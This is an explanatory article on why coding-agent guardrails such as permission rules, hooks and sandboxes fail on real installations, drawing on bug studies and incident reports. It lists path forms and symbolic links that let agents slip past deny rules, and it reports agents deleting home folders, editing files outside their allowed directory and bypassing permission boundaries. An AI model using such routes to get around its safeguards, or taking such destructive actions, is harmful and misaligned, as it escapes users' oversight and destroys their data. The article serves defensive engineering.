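# Why agent guardrails that pass internal tests fail on real user installations

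## What is an agent guardrail, and what does an internal test of one check?

An agent guardrail is code that blocks an AI agent's actions on a computer, asks the user to confirm them, or limits what they can affect. An agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions, such as running a shell command or editing a file, and ordinary software carries them out. The best-known agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, write software. A programmer opens one in a project folder and asks for a bug fix, and the agent reads files, edits some of them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. It usually has the programmer's own access to the machine, which includes much that the bug fix doesn't require, such as other projects, saved passwords and the keys to company servers. Guardrails are meant to protect these from the agent's mistakes.

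Developers test their guardrails before release. Some guardrails pass every test and then do nothing on a customer's machine. Engineers call this a field failure, meaning a failure in real use after release. The cause is usually an ordinary difference from the test setup, such as a folder in another location, a different shell, or an agent that has updated itself since the test.

The model acts on the computer only through the software around it, called the harness, which sends it context, receives its requests and carries them out. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) studies the source code of eleven such systems and defines an agent as a model plus a harness, with safety and permissions as one of the harness's seven subsystems. The size of that subsystem varies widely. In Mini-SWE-Agent, a research system of about 100 lines, it only limits cost and the number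 of steps. In Codex, it includes policy rules, a second model that reviews approvals, and operating-system confinement on three platforms.

De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, makes control part of the definition: a harness must contain at least one control mechanism that does not depend on the model's obedience. The same test separates a guardrail from an instruction. A line in the prompt asking the model to leave the keys alone may well help, but the model can disregard it. A guardrail is ordinary code, so it has ordinary bugs. (The older term "test harness", for software that runs other code under test, names something different.)

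### Permission rules, hooks and sandboxes

A model acts by writing tool calls, which are structured requests to run a command, edit a file or use some other tool. A permission rule is a line of configuration that allows, denies or requires confirmation for a class of tool calls. The harness enforces the rules by checking each call against them. According to Anthropic, deny rules in Claude Code override ask rules, and ask rules override allow rules, however specific the allow rule is. Docker's *Permissions* gives the order for its own agent as deny, then allow, then ask. A call that matches both an allow rule and an ask rule would therefore stop for confirmation in Claude Code but run in Docker's agent.

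A hook is a program that the user supplies and the harness runs at a fixed point, for example before each tool call. *YUL* (2026), a paper on software supply chains for coding agents, stresses that the harness runs the hook every time, without relying on the model's judgment. When a hook blocks a call, the model receives the hook's message in place of a result and can try again with a corrected call. The hook decides whether to block the call, and the harness has to start the hook, read its output and act on it.

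The remaining kind of guardrail is the sandbox, which the operating system enforces to limit the files and network addresses a process can reach. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start, but not the built-in file tools or hooks. Users have to turn it on, and it isn't available on native Windows. OpenAI says Codex applies a sandbox automatically in its default permissions mode and pairs it with an approval policy that sets when the agent must stop and ask.

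A user therefore learns little from seeing the word "guardrail" on a feature list. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model (2026)* compared five harnesses and found that some had no runtime sandbox and some had only limited hooks. A University of Vermont guide to Claude Code notes that an agent can reach the same file through the built-in file tools or the shell, and that a control on one route does not automatically cover the other.

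### The path of one tool call

Suppose a developer, Dana, writes a guard on a Mac for other people to install. It must stop edits to `.ssh`, the folder in the user's home folder that holds SSH keys (small files that log a person in to servers without a password), and it must stop deletions outside the project. Dana writes a deny rule to protect the keys. "Outside the project" is hard to express as a rule about command text, so Dana also writes a hook, a short script that inspects shell commands for deletions. The script also checks the path of every file edit, as a second defence for the keys.

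Dana's project is in `/Users/dana/shop`. The agent is working in a subfolder, `api`, and tries to clear some cached files with `rm -r ../cache/*`, which goes up one folder and deletes everything in `cache`. Claude Code then handles the call as follows.

1. The model writes the request. It names a tool, `Bash`, and gives the command as a piece of text. Nothing on the disk has changed and no guardrail has acted.
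2. The harness runs the hook. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, the hook receives a small document in JSON, a common text format for data, with the tool's name, its input and the current working directory, which is the folder from which a process interprets relative paths. For a file edit, the harness has already turned the path into a full one. A shell command arrives as the model wrote it, with `..` and `*` still in place, so the script has to work out for itself where `../cache` is. It can answer deny, ask or allow, or say nothing and leave the matter to the later checks.
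3. The harness matches the rules. If the hook has not already denied the call, Anthropic gives the order as deny rules, ask rules, the session's permission mode (a general setting for how much to approve without asking) and allow rules. A deny rule holds even when the hook answered "allow". For shell commands the rules compare text. For file edits they compare paths, including the real location of a file that the agent reaches through a link. If nothing settles the question, the user normally gets a prompt.
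4. The shell expands the command. It replaces `*` with the names of the files in the folder, as it would replace `~` with the location of the home folder. The hook and the rules have finished by now, and neither sees the result.
5. The operating system finds the files and deletes them. It starts from the working directory, climbs one level for `..`, follows any links and arrives at actual files. This whole conversion, from a written path to the file it refers to, is path resolution. A sandbox acts here, if there is one, by refusing access to anything outside the permitted places.

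The command empties a cache inside the project when it runs from `shop/api`, but it empties `/Users/dana/cache`, which is outside the project, when it runs from `shop`. A hook that ignores the working directory cannot distinguish the two cases.

The early checks work from the agent's request, so they have to predict which files it will touch. The sandbox doesn't have to predict this, but within a folder where a command may write, it can't distinguish a stale log from somebody's thesis. An edit through the built-in file tool skips step 4 and, in Claude Code, is not sandboxed at step 5, so only the rule and the hook can stop such an edit to Dana's SSH keys.

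### What the unit test holds fixed

A unit test runs one piece of code on a prepared input and checks the output. Dana saves some requests from a real session and runs the script on them. The script should allow `rm -r ../cache/*` when the working directory is `shop/api` and deny it when the working directory is `shop`. It should also deny an edit to `/Users/dana/.ssh/config` and allow an edit to a project file. The script passes all four cases.

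The test is a perfectly good one. But each saved request carries facts about Dana's Mac that nobody wrote down as assumptions.

| Fixed by the test | On Dana's Mac | On other people's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Home folder | `/Users/dana` | Under `/home` on Linux or `C:\Users` on Windows, or behind a link to another disk |
| Working directory | The project folder or one subfolder | Wherever the user starts the agent, and wherever the agent moves afterwards |
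| Shell | A Unix shell | Git Bash or PowerShell on Windows |
| Operating system | macOS, with sandbox support built in | Linux, where the user may have to install the sandbox's components; native Windows, where Claude Code has no sandbox |
| Agent version | The release Dana had that week | An older or newer release, which can produce version skew: components that must work together, at versions nobody tested together |
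| Request format | A tool called `Bash`, paths with forward slashes | Other tool names, paths with backslashes, or field drift: a change in the name, number or meaning of the data fields that one component sends and another reads |

The sample hook that Anthropic publishes for Macs and Linux also calls `jq`, a small program for reading JSON. The user has to install it and make sure the shell can find it. A developer who installed `jq` years ago may not think to mention this.

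Differences like these cause bugs in practice. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (Zhang, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) classified 3,864 bugs reported by users of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. It traced 154 to operating system restrictions, 132 to paths and directory layouts, 127 to environment variables (named settings that programs inherit from the system), 118 to differences between shells, and 34 each to the version of the software that runs the tool and to differences between file systems. Together, these make up about 15 percent of the bugs. The figures cover the tools as a whole, and presumably most of these bugs were an inconvenience and exposed nothing. They are evidence that developers miss differences between machines, but they don't measure how often such a difference disables a guardrail.

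### Three outcomes, and the opposite error

Dana's test calls the script directly, which is a larger gap than any in the table. On a user's machine, the harness has to start the script and then interpret its result. The guard can fail at either step even if the script works correctly.

Dana's hook may never run. On Windows without Git Bash, Claude Code does not offer the model a Bash tool and sends shell commands through PowerShell, so a hook registered only for `Bash` never fires, as Anthropic warns. Registering the hook for both Bash and PowerShell fixes this. The hook can also fail to run on a Mac. According to Anthropic, Claude Code loads a project's shared hooks from the settings folder of the current working directory and does not look in parent folders. If Dana stored the hook in the settings of `shop`, someone who opens the agent in `shop/api` starts work without it. Installing the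 hook in the user's own settings, which apply to every project, avoids this problem.

The script may run but decide wrongly. On Windows, the path of a file edit arrives with backslashes, so a script that looks for `/.ssh/` doesn't find it and doesn't block an edit in the SSH key folder. Adding a line that converts backslashes to forward slashes before the comparison fixes this. Dana's deny rule may still catch the edit, because Claude Code converts Windows paths before it matches rules, which is a decent argument for having both the rule and the script.

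The hook may also make the right decision and have it ignored. To deny a call in JSON, the hook must print only the JSON. Some people's shells print a line of text whenever they start. If that line comes before the hook's answer, the harness treats the whole output as plain text, finds no decision in it, and passes the call on to the rules. Silencing the line fixes this. The harness also ignores a denial that arrives after the hook's time limit, or one that the script signals with the wrong exit code (the number a program returns when it finishes). Dana's unit test doesn't catch these failures because the script did produce the right answer.

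In each of these cases, the hook fails to stop the action. A guardrail fails open if an error in it lets the action proceed, and fails closed if the error blocks the action. A failure is silent if neither the software nor the user detects it as it happens.

Running the complete agent on Dana's Mac would test whether the agent starts the hook and reads its reply, but only on that Mac. Dogfooding, in which a developer's own staff use the product in their daily work before or alongside customers, adds more machines, though they may be quite similar. A canary release sends an update to a small share of installations, and to more only if those stay healthy. This covers a real variety of installations, but it means testing on customers.

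A guard can also err by blocking harmless work. Anthropic's sample hook denies any command that contains `rm -rf`, and in the worked example it blocks the deletion of `/tmp/build`, a scratch folder. That is fine for a demonstration, but in daily use it can lead an irritated user to remove protection. Claude Code has no setting that disables one hook and keeps it in the configuration, so the user can either delete the hook's entry or switch off hooks in general. The second option also disables guards that work well, except any that an administrator has locked in place.

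The same hidden assumptions can also cause this error. If Dana's script hard-codes `/Users/dana/shop` as the project's location, then on a colleague's machine the guard treats every deletion as outside the project and blocks it. The colleague will soon notice and report the problem, but a user whose guard never ran will see nothing wrong until the agent deletes something it shouldn't.

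## How many defects escape internal testing, and why?

Nobody has published the share of guardrail defects that escape a developer's own tests. Calculating it would require a complete list of the defects, including those no user has encountered yet. Even for ordinary software, the figures are rough. In *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?*, Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) collected about 193,500 bug fixes from open-source C, C++ and Java projects and judged that 7,128 of them repaired a defect that had surfaced after release. That is 3.7 percent of the fixes, but it isn't the rate at which defects escape, because they discarded every case whose timing they couldn't settle and couldn't count defects that nobody had reported.

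Researchers can study why defects escape internal testing more easily than they can measure what share escape. They can take failures that users have reported and ask what the developer would have needed to find each one before release.

### Faults that a tester could hardly have found

In *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures*, Gazzola, Mariani and colleagues (2017) examined 119 bug reports for factors that would have made the fault extremely hard to find in the developer's own environment. They found such a factor in 83 cases (70 percent) and attributed the other 36 to bad testing. They selected the 119 from 567 reports from 2015 and 2016, excluding those that contained only a crash record. Of the 119, 63 concerned three plugins for Eclipse (a program for writing software), 26 concerned the office suite OpenOffice, and 30 concerned Nuxeo (a system for managing website content).

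The rarest cause of the study's 83 hard faults, with only two cases, is an irreproducible execution condition, meaning one the developer can't create before release. In one case, EclipseLink, a plugin that stores Java objects in a database, silently skipped any class that contained a lambda expression (a compact way to write a function). Java gained lambda expressions in version 8, after the plugin's developers had done their work, so their tests couldn't have included one. Such faults could well be more common in agent guardrails, since Dana's guard has to work with releases of the agent that don't exist yet.

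An unknown application condition is an input that a tester could easily have tried if anything in the documentation had suggested it. For example, Subversive, a version-control plugin, failed on folders whose names ended in a space. Measuring how much of the code the tests run doesn't expose such a gap, because the fault is often missing code. Tests can run every line of Dana's script without revealing that it lacks a line to convert backslashes.

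A program's environment can cause similar surprises, which Gazzola and colleagues call unknown environment conditions. For example, EclipseLink could crash under heavy load on one company's version of Java, which had an undocumented change in the order of some operations. Dana likewise has no list of what other people's shells print when they start.

Most of the hard faults come from combinatorial explosion, where the documentation covers every condition and a tester could reproduce any one of them, but there are too many combinations to try. For instance, Subversive's file comparison failed when one side was a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) and the linked file had been moved. A specific input caused the trouble in only 18 percent of the combinatorial cases, and the software's surroundings caused it in the rest.

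If Dana allows for three operating systems, three shells, five agent releases, four home folder layouts and four starting directories, she has 720 combinations to test. The four saved requests cover two of them. Combinatorial test design can reduce the 720 to a few dozen runs, but someone must first identify the five things that vary.

Bad testing covers the faults that had no such reason for escaping. For example, Subversive reported a conflict between two identical files that had received the same changes on two branches, and detecting conflicts is one of the plugin's main functions. Some evidence suggests that agent developers leave similar gaps. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026) measured how often bug fixes came with tests in several agent-building toolkits, and found that the testing effort didn't match where the bugs were. The largest share, 25 percent, was in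 the layer that adapts a toolkit to different models.

Agents add a difficulty that Eclipse didn't have, because a model writes part of the program's input. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) covers bugs in Codex, Gemini CLI and two agent-building toolkits, all of which appear only after a particular response from the model. A test that uses a saved request replays what a model wrote once. Even on a machine that hasn't changed, a newer model may phrase the same deletion in a way that the guard's author never saw.

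### How far to trust the 70 percent

The 70 percent is a share of the faults that escaped, so it doesn't measure how many faults there were to begin with. With 119 reports, sampling error alone is about eight percentage points either way, and the reports cover three families of software over a short period.

A larger worry is that the line between combinatorial explosion and bad testing depends on what one expects of a tester. The researchers counted the moved symbolic link as a hard case, but someone who writes path checks for a living and knows that links exist might reasonably call it an oversight. Two of the researchers classified the reports independently and the whole team discussed the disagreements, which guards against careless errors but doesn't settle where to draw the line. When they had no specification to consult, they called a condition unknown if it seemed largely unrelated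 to the feature's purpose.

Gazzola and colleagues think that 70 percent is, if anything, too low, because an incomplete report can omit the condition that made a fault hard to find. For guardrails, the figure could also be too high, because home folders, shells and symbolic links are now well-known hazards, and a developer who has read a list of them has less excuse for missing one.

The study's other results depend less on this judgment, though they cover only the 83 hard cases. In 78 percent of these cases, something in the user's environment played an essential part. Resources such as files and databases were involved in 49 percent and the operating system in 20 percent. Resources here include the content of a user's own documents, so the 49 percent is not a count of path errors. OpenOffice, for example, crashed on a text of more than 375 pages.

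Gazzola and colleagues could determine how many user actions led to 70 of the failures, and 54 of those took no more than three. So the actions were ordinary, but the developers had lacked the right file, link or setting to test them on.

The failure was silent in 44 of the 83 cases (53 percent). Another 25 ended in an unhandled crash, and in the remaining 14 the program reported the problem.

### Defects in old code

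Cotroneo and colleagues compared their 7,128 post-release defects with an equal number of pre-release defects from the same projects, because studying escaped defects alone can't show how they differ from the defects that tests catch.

They had to infer which was which, because projects seldom record this in a usable form. They began with changes whose descriptions contained "fix", "bug", "resolve" or "patch", and linked each change to its entry in the project's issue tracker, the public list where people report and discuss problems. A program then classified each entry as follows.

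1. It read the labels, to separate defects from feature requests and questions.
2. If the entry was still ambiguous, it searched the text. Phrases such as "steps to reproduce" or "expected behavior", or a description of the reporter's operating system, counted as signs of a user with a released version. References to automated test runs, testing tools or development branches counted as signs of a defect that somebody had caught before release.
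3. If the text didn't settle the matter, it looked at who had reported the problem. An outsider pointed to a post-release defect, and a member of the project pointed, weakly, to a pre-release one.
4. If the signs conflicted, or there were none, it discarded the entry.

Two doctoral students and a postdoctoral researcher then checked 400 entries by hand and disagreed with the program on only 12, or 3 percent. That agreement is good, but the checkers worked largely from the same labels and text as the program, so both could misclassify an entry if a staff member had filled in the "steps to reproduce" box on a project's standard form.

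The comparison covered the size, complexity and history of the functions that contained the defects. The largest difference was in age. In the C and C++ projects, a randomly chosen post-release defect is in an older function than a randomly chosen pre-release defect about 81 percent of the time (a Cliff's delta of 0.63). In Java the figure is about 69 percent. In C and C++, the functions with post-release defects also differed moderately from those with pre-release defects in how much they had changed in the past and in their density of earlier bugs. Size and complexity differed little in either language group.

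Cotroneo and colleagues conclude that defects tend to escape from old, frequently changed code. They argue that such code comes to depend on untested assumptions about state, order and environment. A change can then pass the tests and still break one of those assumptions in production. Post-release defects also took longer to resolve than pre-release ones, with a median of 25 days against 14 in C and C++ and 28 against 14 in Java. The number of people involved hardly rose, and the researchers suspect that most of the extra time went into reconstructing the context of the failure.

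The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is uneven. In Java, the link to frequent change was negligible, and only age and the number of authors showed differences large enough to matter in practice. Some of the age effect may also arise because defects found after release have usually been in the code longer than those caught by tests, so the functions containing them are older by the time they are found.

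It's also unclear how much of this carries over to coding agents. The study covers mature projects in C, C++ and Java, while Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all first appeared in 2025. The explanation is the part most likely to carry over, because a hook's assumptions can become outdated without any change to its own code if the agent around it gets a new release every week.

### What users of coding agents report

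Zhang and colleagues, whose figures on differences between machines appear in the previous section, provide the largest set of bug counts for agents themselves. They used only reports that the three agents' developers had closed by 12 December 2025, and removed duplicates and non-bugs by hand. The table lists the causes most relevant to guardrails alongside those they attribute to the AI model's own behaviour, such as ignored instructions and wrong output.

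| Root cause | Bugs | Share of all 3,864 |
|---|---|---|
| Request formats: an interface rejects a request because of its structure or values | 325 | 8.4% |
| Permissions and security mechanisms | 160 | 4.1% |
| Limits of the operating system or platform | 154 | 4.0% |
| Paths and directory layouts | 132 | 3.4% |
| Environment variables | 127 | 3.3% |
| Differences between shells | 118 | 3.1% |
| Differences between file systems | 34 | 0.9% |
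| AI behaviour, for comparison | 385 | 10.0% |

The engineering causes in the table account for 1,050 bugs, or 27 percent, well over twice the number caused by AI behaviour. A team that worked only on the model's judgment would leave most of these engineering bugs unfixed.

The two largest engineering rows mostly count bugs that differ from a guardrail silently letting too much through. In 85 of the 160 permission bugs, an operation failed because the program had too few privileges, and in another 48 a platform's security restrictions blocked an action. So in at least 133 of the 160, the problem was that something was blocked, not that too much was allowed. The 325 format bugs are mostly easy to notice as well, because the user tends to get an error message when an interface rejects a request. By contrast, a hook that looks for a field under its old name may produce no message.

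Zhang and colleagues also sorted the same bugs by symptom, and three of their groups relate more closely to guardrail failures. The first contains 53 problems with hooks and similar automation: 20 faulty configurations, 23 cases in which the automation didn't start, crashed or stopped early, and 10 in which its behaviour depended on the session or the working directory. The other two contain 41 unauthorised actions and 33 cases of access to files or folders that should have been off limits. The three groups total 127 bugs, or 3.3 percent of all those in the study.

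That is probably the nearest thing to a count of guardrail failures in the study, but it's a loose one, because people also use hooks to tidy up code or send notifications, and an unauthorised action may come from a missing guardrail rather than a defective one. Of the 53 hook problems, 48 concern Claude Code, 5 concern Gemini CLI and none concern Codex. These figures are a poor basis for ranking the products, which differed in what automation they offered and in how many people used it.

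The method is also limited because Zhang and colleagues didn't reproduce the bugs. They worked from the reports, the discussions and whatever logs or code people had posted. Their labels for which reports to keep agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give), but that figure doesn't cover assigning root causes, which is harder.

### Failures that nobody reports

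A defect gets into a study like these only if a user notices the failure, blames the right program and files a report, and the researchers keep that report. Silent guardrail failures are likely to drop out at every stage.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that reporting habits partly explain their 10 percent figure for AI behaviour, since developers report whatever blocks their work and put up with poor output that doesn't. This weakens the comparison in the table. The same reporting bias applies to guardrails, because a guardrail that fails open doesn't block anyone's work.

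The study may also miss cases because it excluded reports attributed to user misuse or configuration errors. That is sensible in a study of bugs, but when Dana's hook fails to load in a subfolder, a maintainer could easily call that a configuration error, even though the user is unprotected whatever the cause is called.

Zhang and colleagues also can't turn their count of 132 path bugs into a failure rate, because they can't know how many installations or sessions ran without such a bug. A popular feature with a rare defect may collect more reports than an obscure feature that hardly ever works.

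An example with invented numbers illustrates how few reports a broken guard might generate. Suppose 10,000 people install a guard that doesn't work on 500 of their machines, and on each of those machines the agent has a 1 in 200 chance per working day of trying something the guard should have stopped. After 20 working days, about 48 of the 500 users have had at least one unguarded action. If half of them notice, and one in ten of those reports it, the developer receives two or three reports. If a defect instead crashed the agent at startup on the same 500 machines, the same reporting rate would produce about 50 reports, most of them on the first day. An extreme example of such a visible failure is the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike released in July 2024, which crashed millions of Windows computers.

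The same reasoning applies to Gazzola and colleagues' finding that 53 percent of failures were silent. Their data include only silent failures that somebody eventually noticed, so the true share among hard field faults is probably higher, though nobody can say by how much.

### Studies closer to guardrails

None of the three studies separates guardrails from the rest of the code, so applying their results to guardrails is an inference. One reason to apply them is that a permission rule or hook has to deal with the same paths, shells and data formats as the rest of a coding agent. But vendors presumably test permission code more thoroughly than interface features such as scroll bars, and a guard is often short enough to check line by line. Several studies from 2026 come closer to showing whether this extra care makes up for the lack of complaints, but none settles the question.

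In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) screened 16,586 reports about AI coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures in everyday use, with no attacker involved. A failure could carry several labels. They labelled 134 as destructive operations and 100 as authorisation bypasses, where an agent got past an access control, a deny list or a permission boundary. In one case, an agent modified source files in a separate repository, outside the directory it was allowed to work in.

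However, Al Hasan and Biswas categorize what the agent did, not why nothing stopped it. Any of the 100 bypasses may have resulted from a defective rule, a rule that never covered the case, or no enforcement at all. They also left out six agent frameworks whose issue trackers were dominated by tool-level and usage problems, including errors in the local environment, and removed setup errors from the rest. This was a fair choice for a study of AI model failures, but it excluded many of the reports in which an ordinary guardrail defect would appear.

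Kwon (2026), in *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*, looks specifically at guardrail code, though on a very small scale. Kwon had an AI model review five files from agent projects, most of which handle permissions, and the model reported 49 defects. Kwon classes 14 of them as silent failures, in which an error produces a normal-looking result. In one file, for example, any unexpected error returned "deny", so the rest of the program couldn't distinguish a fault from a genuine refusal. That guardrail fails closed, but its developer might never learn that it's broken. In another finding, the code recorded a permission meant for one session as permanent.

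All five files came from projects with automated checks. Kwon says those checks had flagged none of the defects, but didn't rerun them to confirm this. The paper provides a decent set of examples, but its numbers need caution for other reasons too. Kwon says all 49 defects fit into four classes, but the class counts add up to 41. A human reviewer, working separately, listed eight problems in the same files, and the AI review found only two of them in full and three in part. Kwon also withdrew one result about the severity of the defects, and a second test didn't reproduce the advantage of the structured review method being evaluated.

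Two other studies test guardrails directly. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) examines control functions in six agent frameworks, including cancellation and time-outs, and finds that the frameworks don't always enforce the control they offer. Some designs do enforce it, so the failure isn't inevitable. In *ParseGap*, Li (2026) tests the command checks of eight coding agents on constructed inputs and identifies 17 root causes of error. These tests avoid the reporting problem because they don't depend on users noticing faults. But inputs built to expose a fault don't show how often it matters in normal use.

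Estimating how many defects escape internal testing would require records from real installations. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) offers a small sample. It counts how often hooks ran and how many shell commands were stopped in 74 transcripts of personal Claude Code sessions from September and October 2026. Such counts supply the denominator that public bug reports lack, though only for one user. They still miss the most awkward case, a hook that never started, because it adds nothing to the count of hook runs.

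## Why does a path rule miss the file it was written to protect?

A permission rule compares the text of a path, but the operating system can open the same file through many different paths. If the agent uses a path that the rule's author didn't think of, a deny rule won't match it, and the request goes on to the next check.

In the table, a naive checker applies Dana's rule for the SSH keys. It compares the rule with the request character by character, except that `**` matches any text. Omar, a colleague, works on Windows and also uses WSL, the Windows Subsystem for Linux, to run Linux programs there.

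| Rule as written | Path as requested | File actually opened | Does the text match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/Users/dana/.ssh/**` | `/Users/dana/.ssh/config` | Dana's SSH settings | Yes |
| `/Users/dana/.ssh/**` | `~/.ssh/config` | Dana's SSH settings | No |
| `/Users/dana/.ssh/**` | `$HOME/.ssh/config` | Dana's SSH settings | No |
| `/Users/dana/.ssh/**` | `../../.ssh/config`, from `shop/api` | Dana's SSH settings | No |
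| `/Users/dana/.ssh/**` | `/Users/dana/.ss*/config`, in a shell command | Dana's SSH settings | No |
| `/Users/dana/.ssh/**` | `/Users/dana/shop/keys/config`, where `keys` is a link to `.ssh` | Dana's SSH settings | No |
| `/Users/dana/.ssh/**` | `/Users/dana/.SSH/config` | Dana's SSH settings, on most Macs | No |
| `~/.ssh/**` | `C:\Users\omar\.ssh\config` | Omar's Windows SSH settings | No |
| `~/.ssh/**` | `/mnt/c/Users/omar/.ssh/config`, from WSL | Omar's Windows SSH settings | No |

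Most of these forms turn up in ordinary work. A model writes `~` because it is common in manuals, uses `..` because it is working in a subfolder, and copies full paths from error messages. Claude Code is more sophisticated than this checker and handles several of the rows correctly, but a quickly written hook may well not.

### How Claude Code reads a path rule

Claude Code's rules for reading and editing files use the pattern syntax of `.gitignore`, the file that lists what the version-control program Git should skip. The first characters of a pattern determine where in the file system it starts. The table combines the four forms in Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, as of May 2026, with Anthropic's current account of the single slash.

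| Prefix | Where the pattern starts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `//` | The top of the file system (an absolute path) | `Edit(//Users/dana/.ssh/**)` |
| `~/` | The home folder of whoever runs the agent | `Edit(~/.ssh/**)` |
| `/` | A folder that depends on which settings file holds the rule; for a project's shared settings, the session's main working directory | `Edit(/docs/**)` |
| `./` or none | The current directory | `Edit(src/components/**)` |

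On a Mac, `/Users/dana/.ssh` is normally an absolute path, but in a Claude Code rule it isn't. In a user's own settings, a pattern that starts with one slash is relative to `~/.claude`. If Dana puts `Edit(/Users/dana/.ssh/**)` in her settings, the rule guards `/Users/dana/.claude/Users/dana/.ssh`, a folder that doesn't exist. Starting the path with two slashes fixes the rule on Dana's Mac. For other people, she should use the `~/` form, which refers to each user's home folder.

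A rule can also fail silently because it names the wrong tool. Claude Code accepts `Write(~/.ssh/**)` as a rule to stop the agent from writing to the folder, but according to Anthropic it never checks edits against that rule. The rule has to begin with `Edit`, which covers all the built-in editing tools.

A pattern can also start in the right place and reach the wrong depth. `Read(.env)` covers every `.env` file, where programmers often keep passwords, in the current directory and below it, but none above. If Dana's `.env` is in `shop` and she opens the agent in `shop/api`, the rule doesn't cover it. A deny rule for `src/**` applies to a `src` folder at any depth, but an allow rule with the same pattern applies only to the one directly under the current directory. Classmethod (2026), a Japanese technology company's blog, covered a change to the scope of these allow rules in July and warned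 people with several projects in one repository to expect more prompts.

A rule can also miss a folder whose name contains wildcard characters. Some web frameworks use folder names like `[id]`, but in `.gitignore` syntax square brackets mean "any one of these characters". A handwritten rule for `[id]` therefore matches a folder called `i` or `d` and misses the real one. When a user approves a path through a prompt, Claude Code escapes these characters so that the saved rule matches the literal name, but it doesn't escape them in rules that people write themselves.

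None of this syntax is standard across agents. WorkBuddy's *Permission Rules* describes the same four prefixes for another agent, but that agent treats upper and lower case as the same. Zed, a code editor, uses regular expressions, a different pattern language in which a dot stands for any character. A team that copies its rules from one product to another should test them again.

Even a correct pattern can fail if the matching code has a bug. A Claude Code hook can have a condition that limits it to certain files. The June 2026 release notes, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.176*, list a fix for documented conditions, such as `Read(~/.ssh/**)`, that hadn't matched correctly. A user who copied that pattern from the manual could have had a guard that didn't run.

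### The tilde, and the home folder deleted in December 2025

The shell replaces an unquoted `~` at the start of a word with the path of the home folder. A built-in file tool bypasses the shell, so unless it makes this replacement itself, it treats `~` as an ordinary folder name. According to Docker, a user reported in November 2025 that Claude Code had mistakenly created a folder named `~`. When the agent later tried to remove that folder, the shell expanded the `~` and the command deleted the home folder instead. Writing the name as `./~` avoids the problem.

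Variables also add uncertainty, because their values can differ between processes. In July 2026 the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, who was explaining a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted files in Codex. Most often, the model had tried to point `$HOME` at a temporary folder and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. A check that replaced `$HOME` with its value at startup could block a safe deletion or allow a harmful one. Usually, though, no such check was involved, because the users had given Codex full access, with no sandbox or automatic review.

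The best-known accident of this kind happened in December 2025, when a Mac user asked Claude Code to clean up packages in an old repository and lost their home folder. The closest thing to a first-hand source is the user's Reddit post, *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*. It quotes Claude's diagnosis, written afterwards from the log, that the command was `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three names are folders in the project, and the last is the user's home folder. Willison (2025) republished the diagnosis on 9 December. Claude's reading of the log is decent evidence for the command, though weaker than the log itself.

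No account shows that a guardrail was active. In a Hacker News discussion copied on the site frontpage, one commenter quotes the poster as saying that this was their first trouble with "yolo mode", a common nickname for running an agent without permission prompts. Others doubted that the deletion had happened. Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents, explains the setting that turns prompts off but doesn't say whether this user had used it. If the commenter's quotation is right, the user had removed the prompt that should have stopped the command. The case would then show the damage a stray tilde can do, but it wouldn't show a path check failing.

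An earlier report is closer to a guardrail failure. According to Docker, Mike Wolak reported in October 2025 that Claude Code had run a deletion from the root of the file system on Ubuntu under WSL, with his permission prompts on. Docker blames the permission system for not detecting what the command would expand to before the user approved it. If so, the prompt showed the command as the model wrote it, and the user had to work out which paths it would affect. Docker's account is second-hand and the company has a product to sell, so the case is plausible but not established.

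As of May 2026, Anthropic described a final check against such commands, which asks for confirmation before deleting the home folder or the top of the file system, even if the user has turned off the other prompts. It is unclear whether this check existed in December 2025. According to the news briefing Matins (2026), Anthropic fixed a defect in April 2026 that had let some commands skip the check. When the sandbox was set to run confined commands without asking, those commands also bypassed the check on dangerous paths.

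### A symbolic-link defect, fixed twice

Programs follow symbolic links automatically, so an edit to `shop/keys/config` in Dana's project changes a file in `.ssh`. People use links for harmless reasons, such as sharing one configuration among several projects or moving a large folder to a bigger disk.

Claude Code's deny rules originally did not account for symbolic links. If a user had denied access to a file but the agent could reach a link to it, the agent could open the file through the link. OSV's *Claude Code permission deny bypass through symlink* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, dates the advisory to 3 October 2025 and lists 1.0.120 as the fixed version. Another advisory with nearly the same description followed four months later. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026), dated 6 February, Claude Code "failed to strictly enforce deny rules" when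 it reached files through symbolic links, and version 2.1.7 fixed this.

The two defects differ less than their severity ratings suggest, so the higher rating for the second is poor evidence that the problem had got worse. OSV lists the first at 2.3 out of 10 (low) and GitLab lists the second at 7.5 (high), but the scores come from different versions of the rating scale, and the assessors made different assumptions about how much someone reading the file would learn.

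The second advisory could have two causes. Somebody may have undone the first repair by accident. A regression test, which recreates a repaired defect and checks at every later release that it hasn't come back, would have caught that. Or the first repair may have covered one route to the file and left another open. A regression test for the first route would then have passed at every release while the defect remained. Anthropic may have had no regression test, but the repeat doesn't prove it.

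The public record doesn't show which of these happened. The security company Miggo couldn't find the code change behind the first repair because the public repository had no 1.x versions. GitLab lists every version before 2.1.7 as affected, which would include 1.0.120. This is only weak evidence that the repair was incomplete, because databases often list all earlier versions when nobody has worked out where a defect began.

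A later repair is a clearer example of a missed route. Anthropic notes that before version 2.1.268, a deny rule could miss a file when the rule's path contained a link and the requested path did not. On a Mac, `/etc` is a link to `/private/etc`, so a rule that protected `//etc/**` didn't apply when the agent asked for `/private/etc/hosts`, the file's real location. Tests that put the link in the request would not have found this fault. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.246 Major Updates* (2026) covers an earlier version and appeared in late August, so the repair came after that, close to a year after the first advisory.

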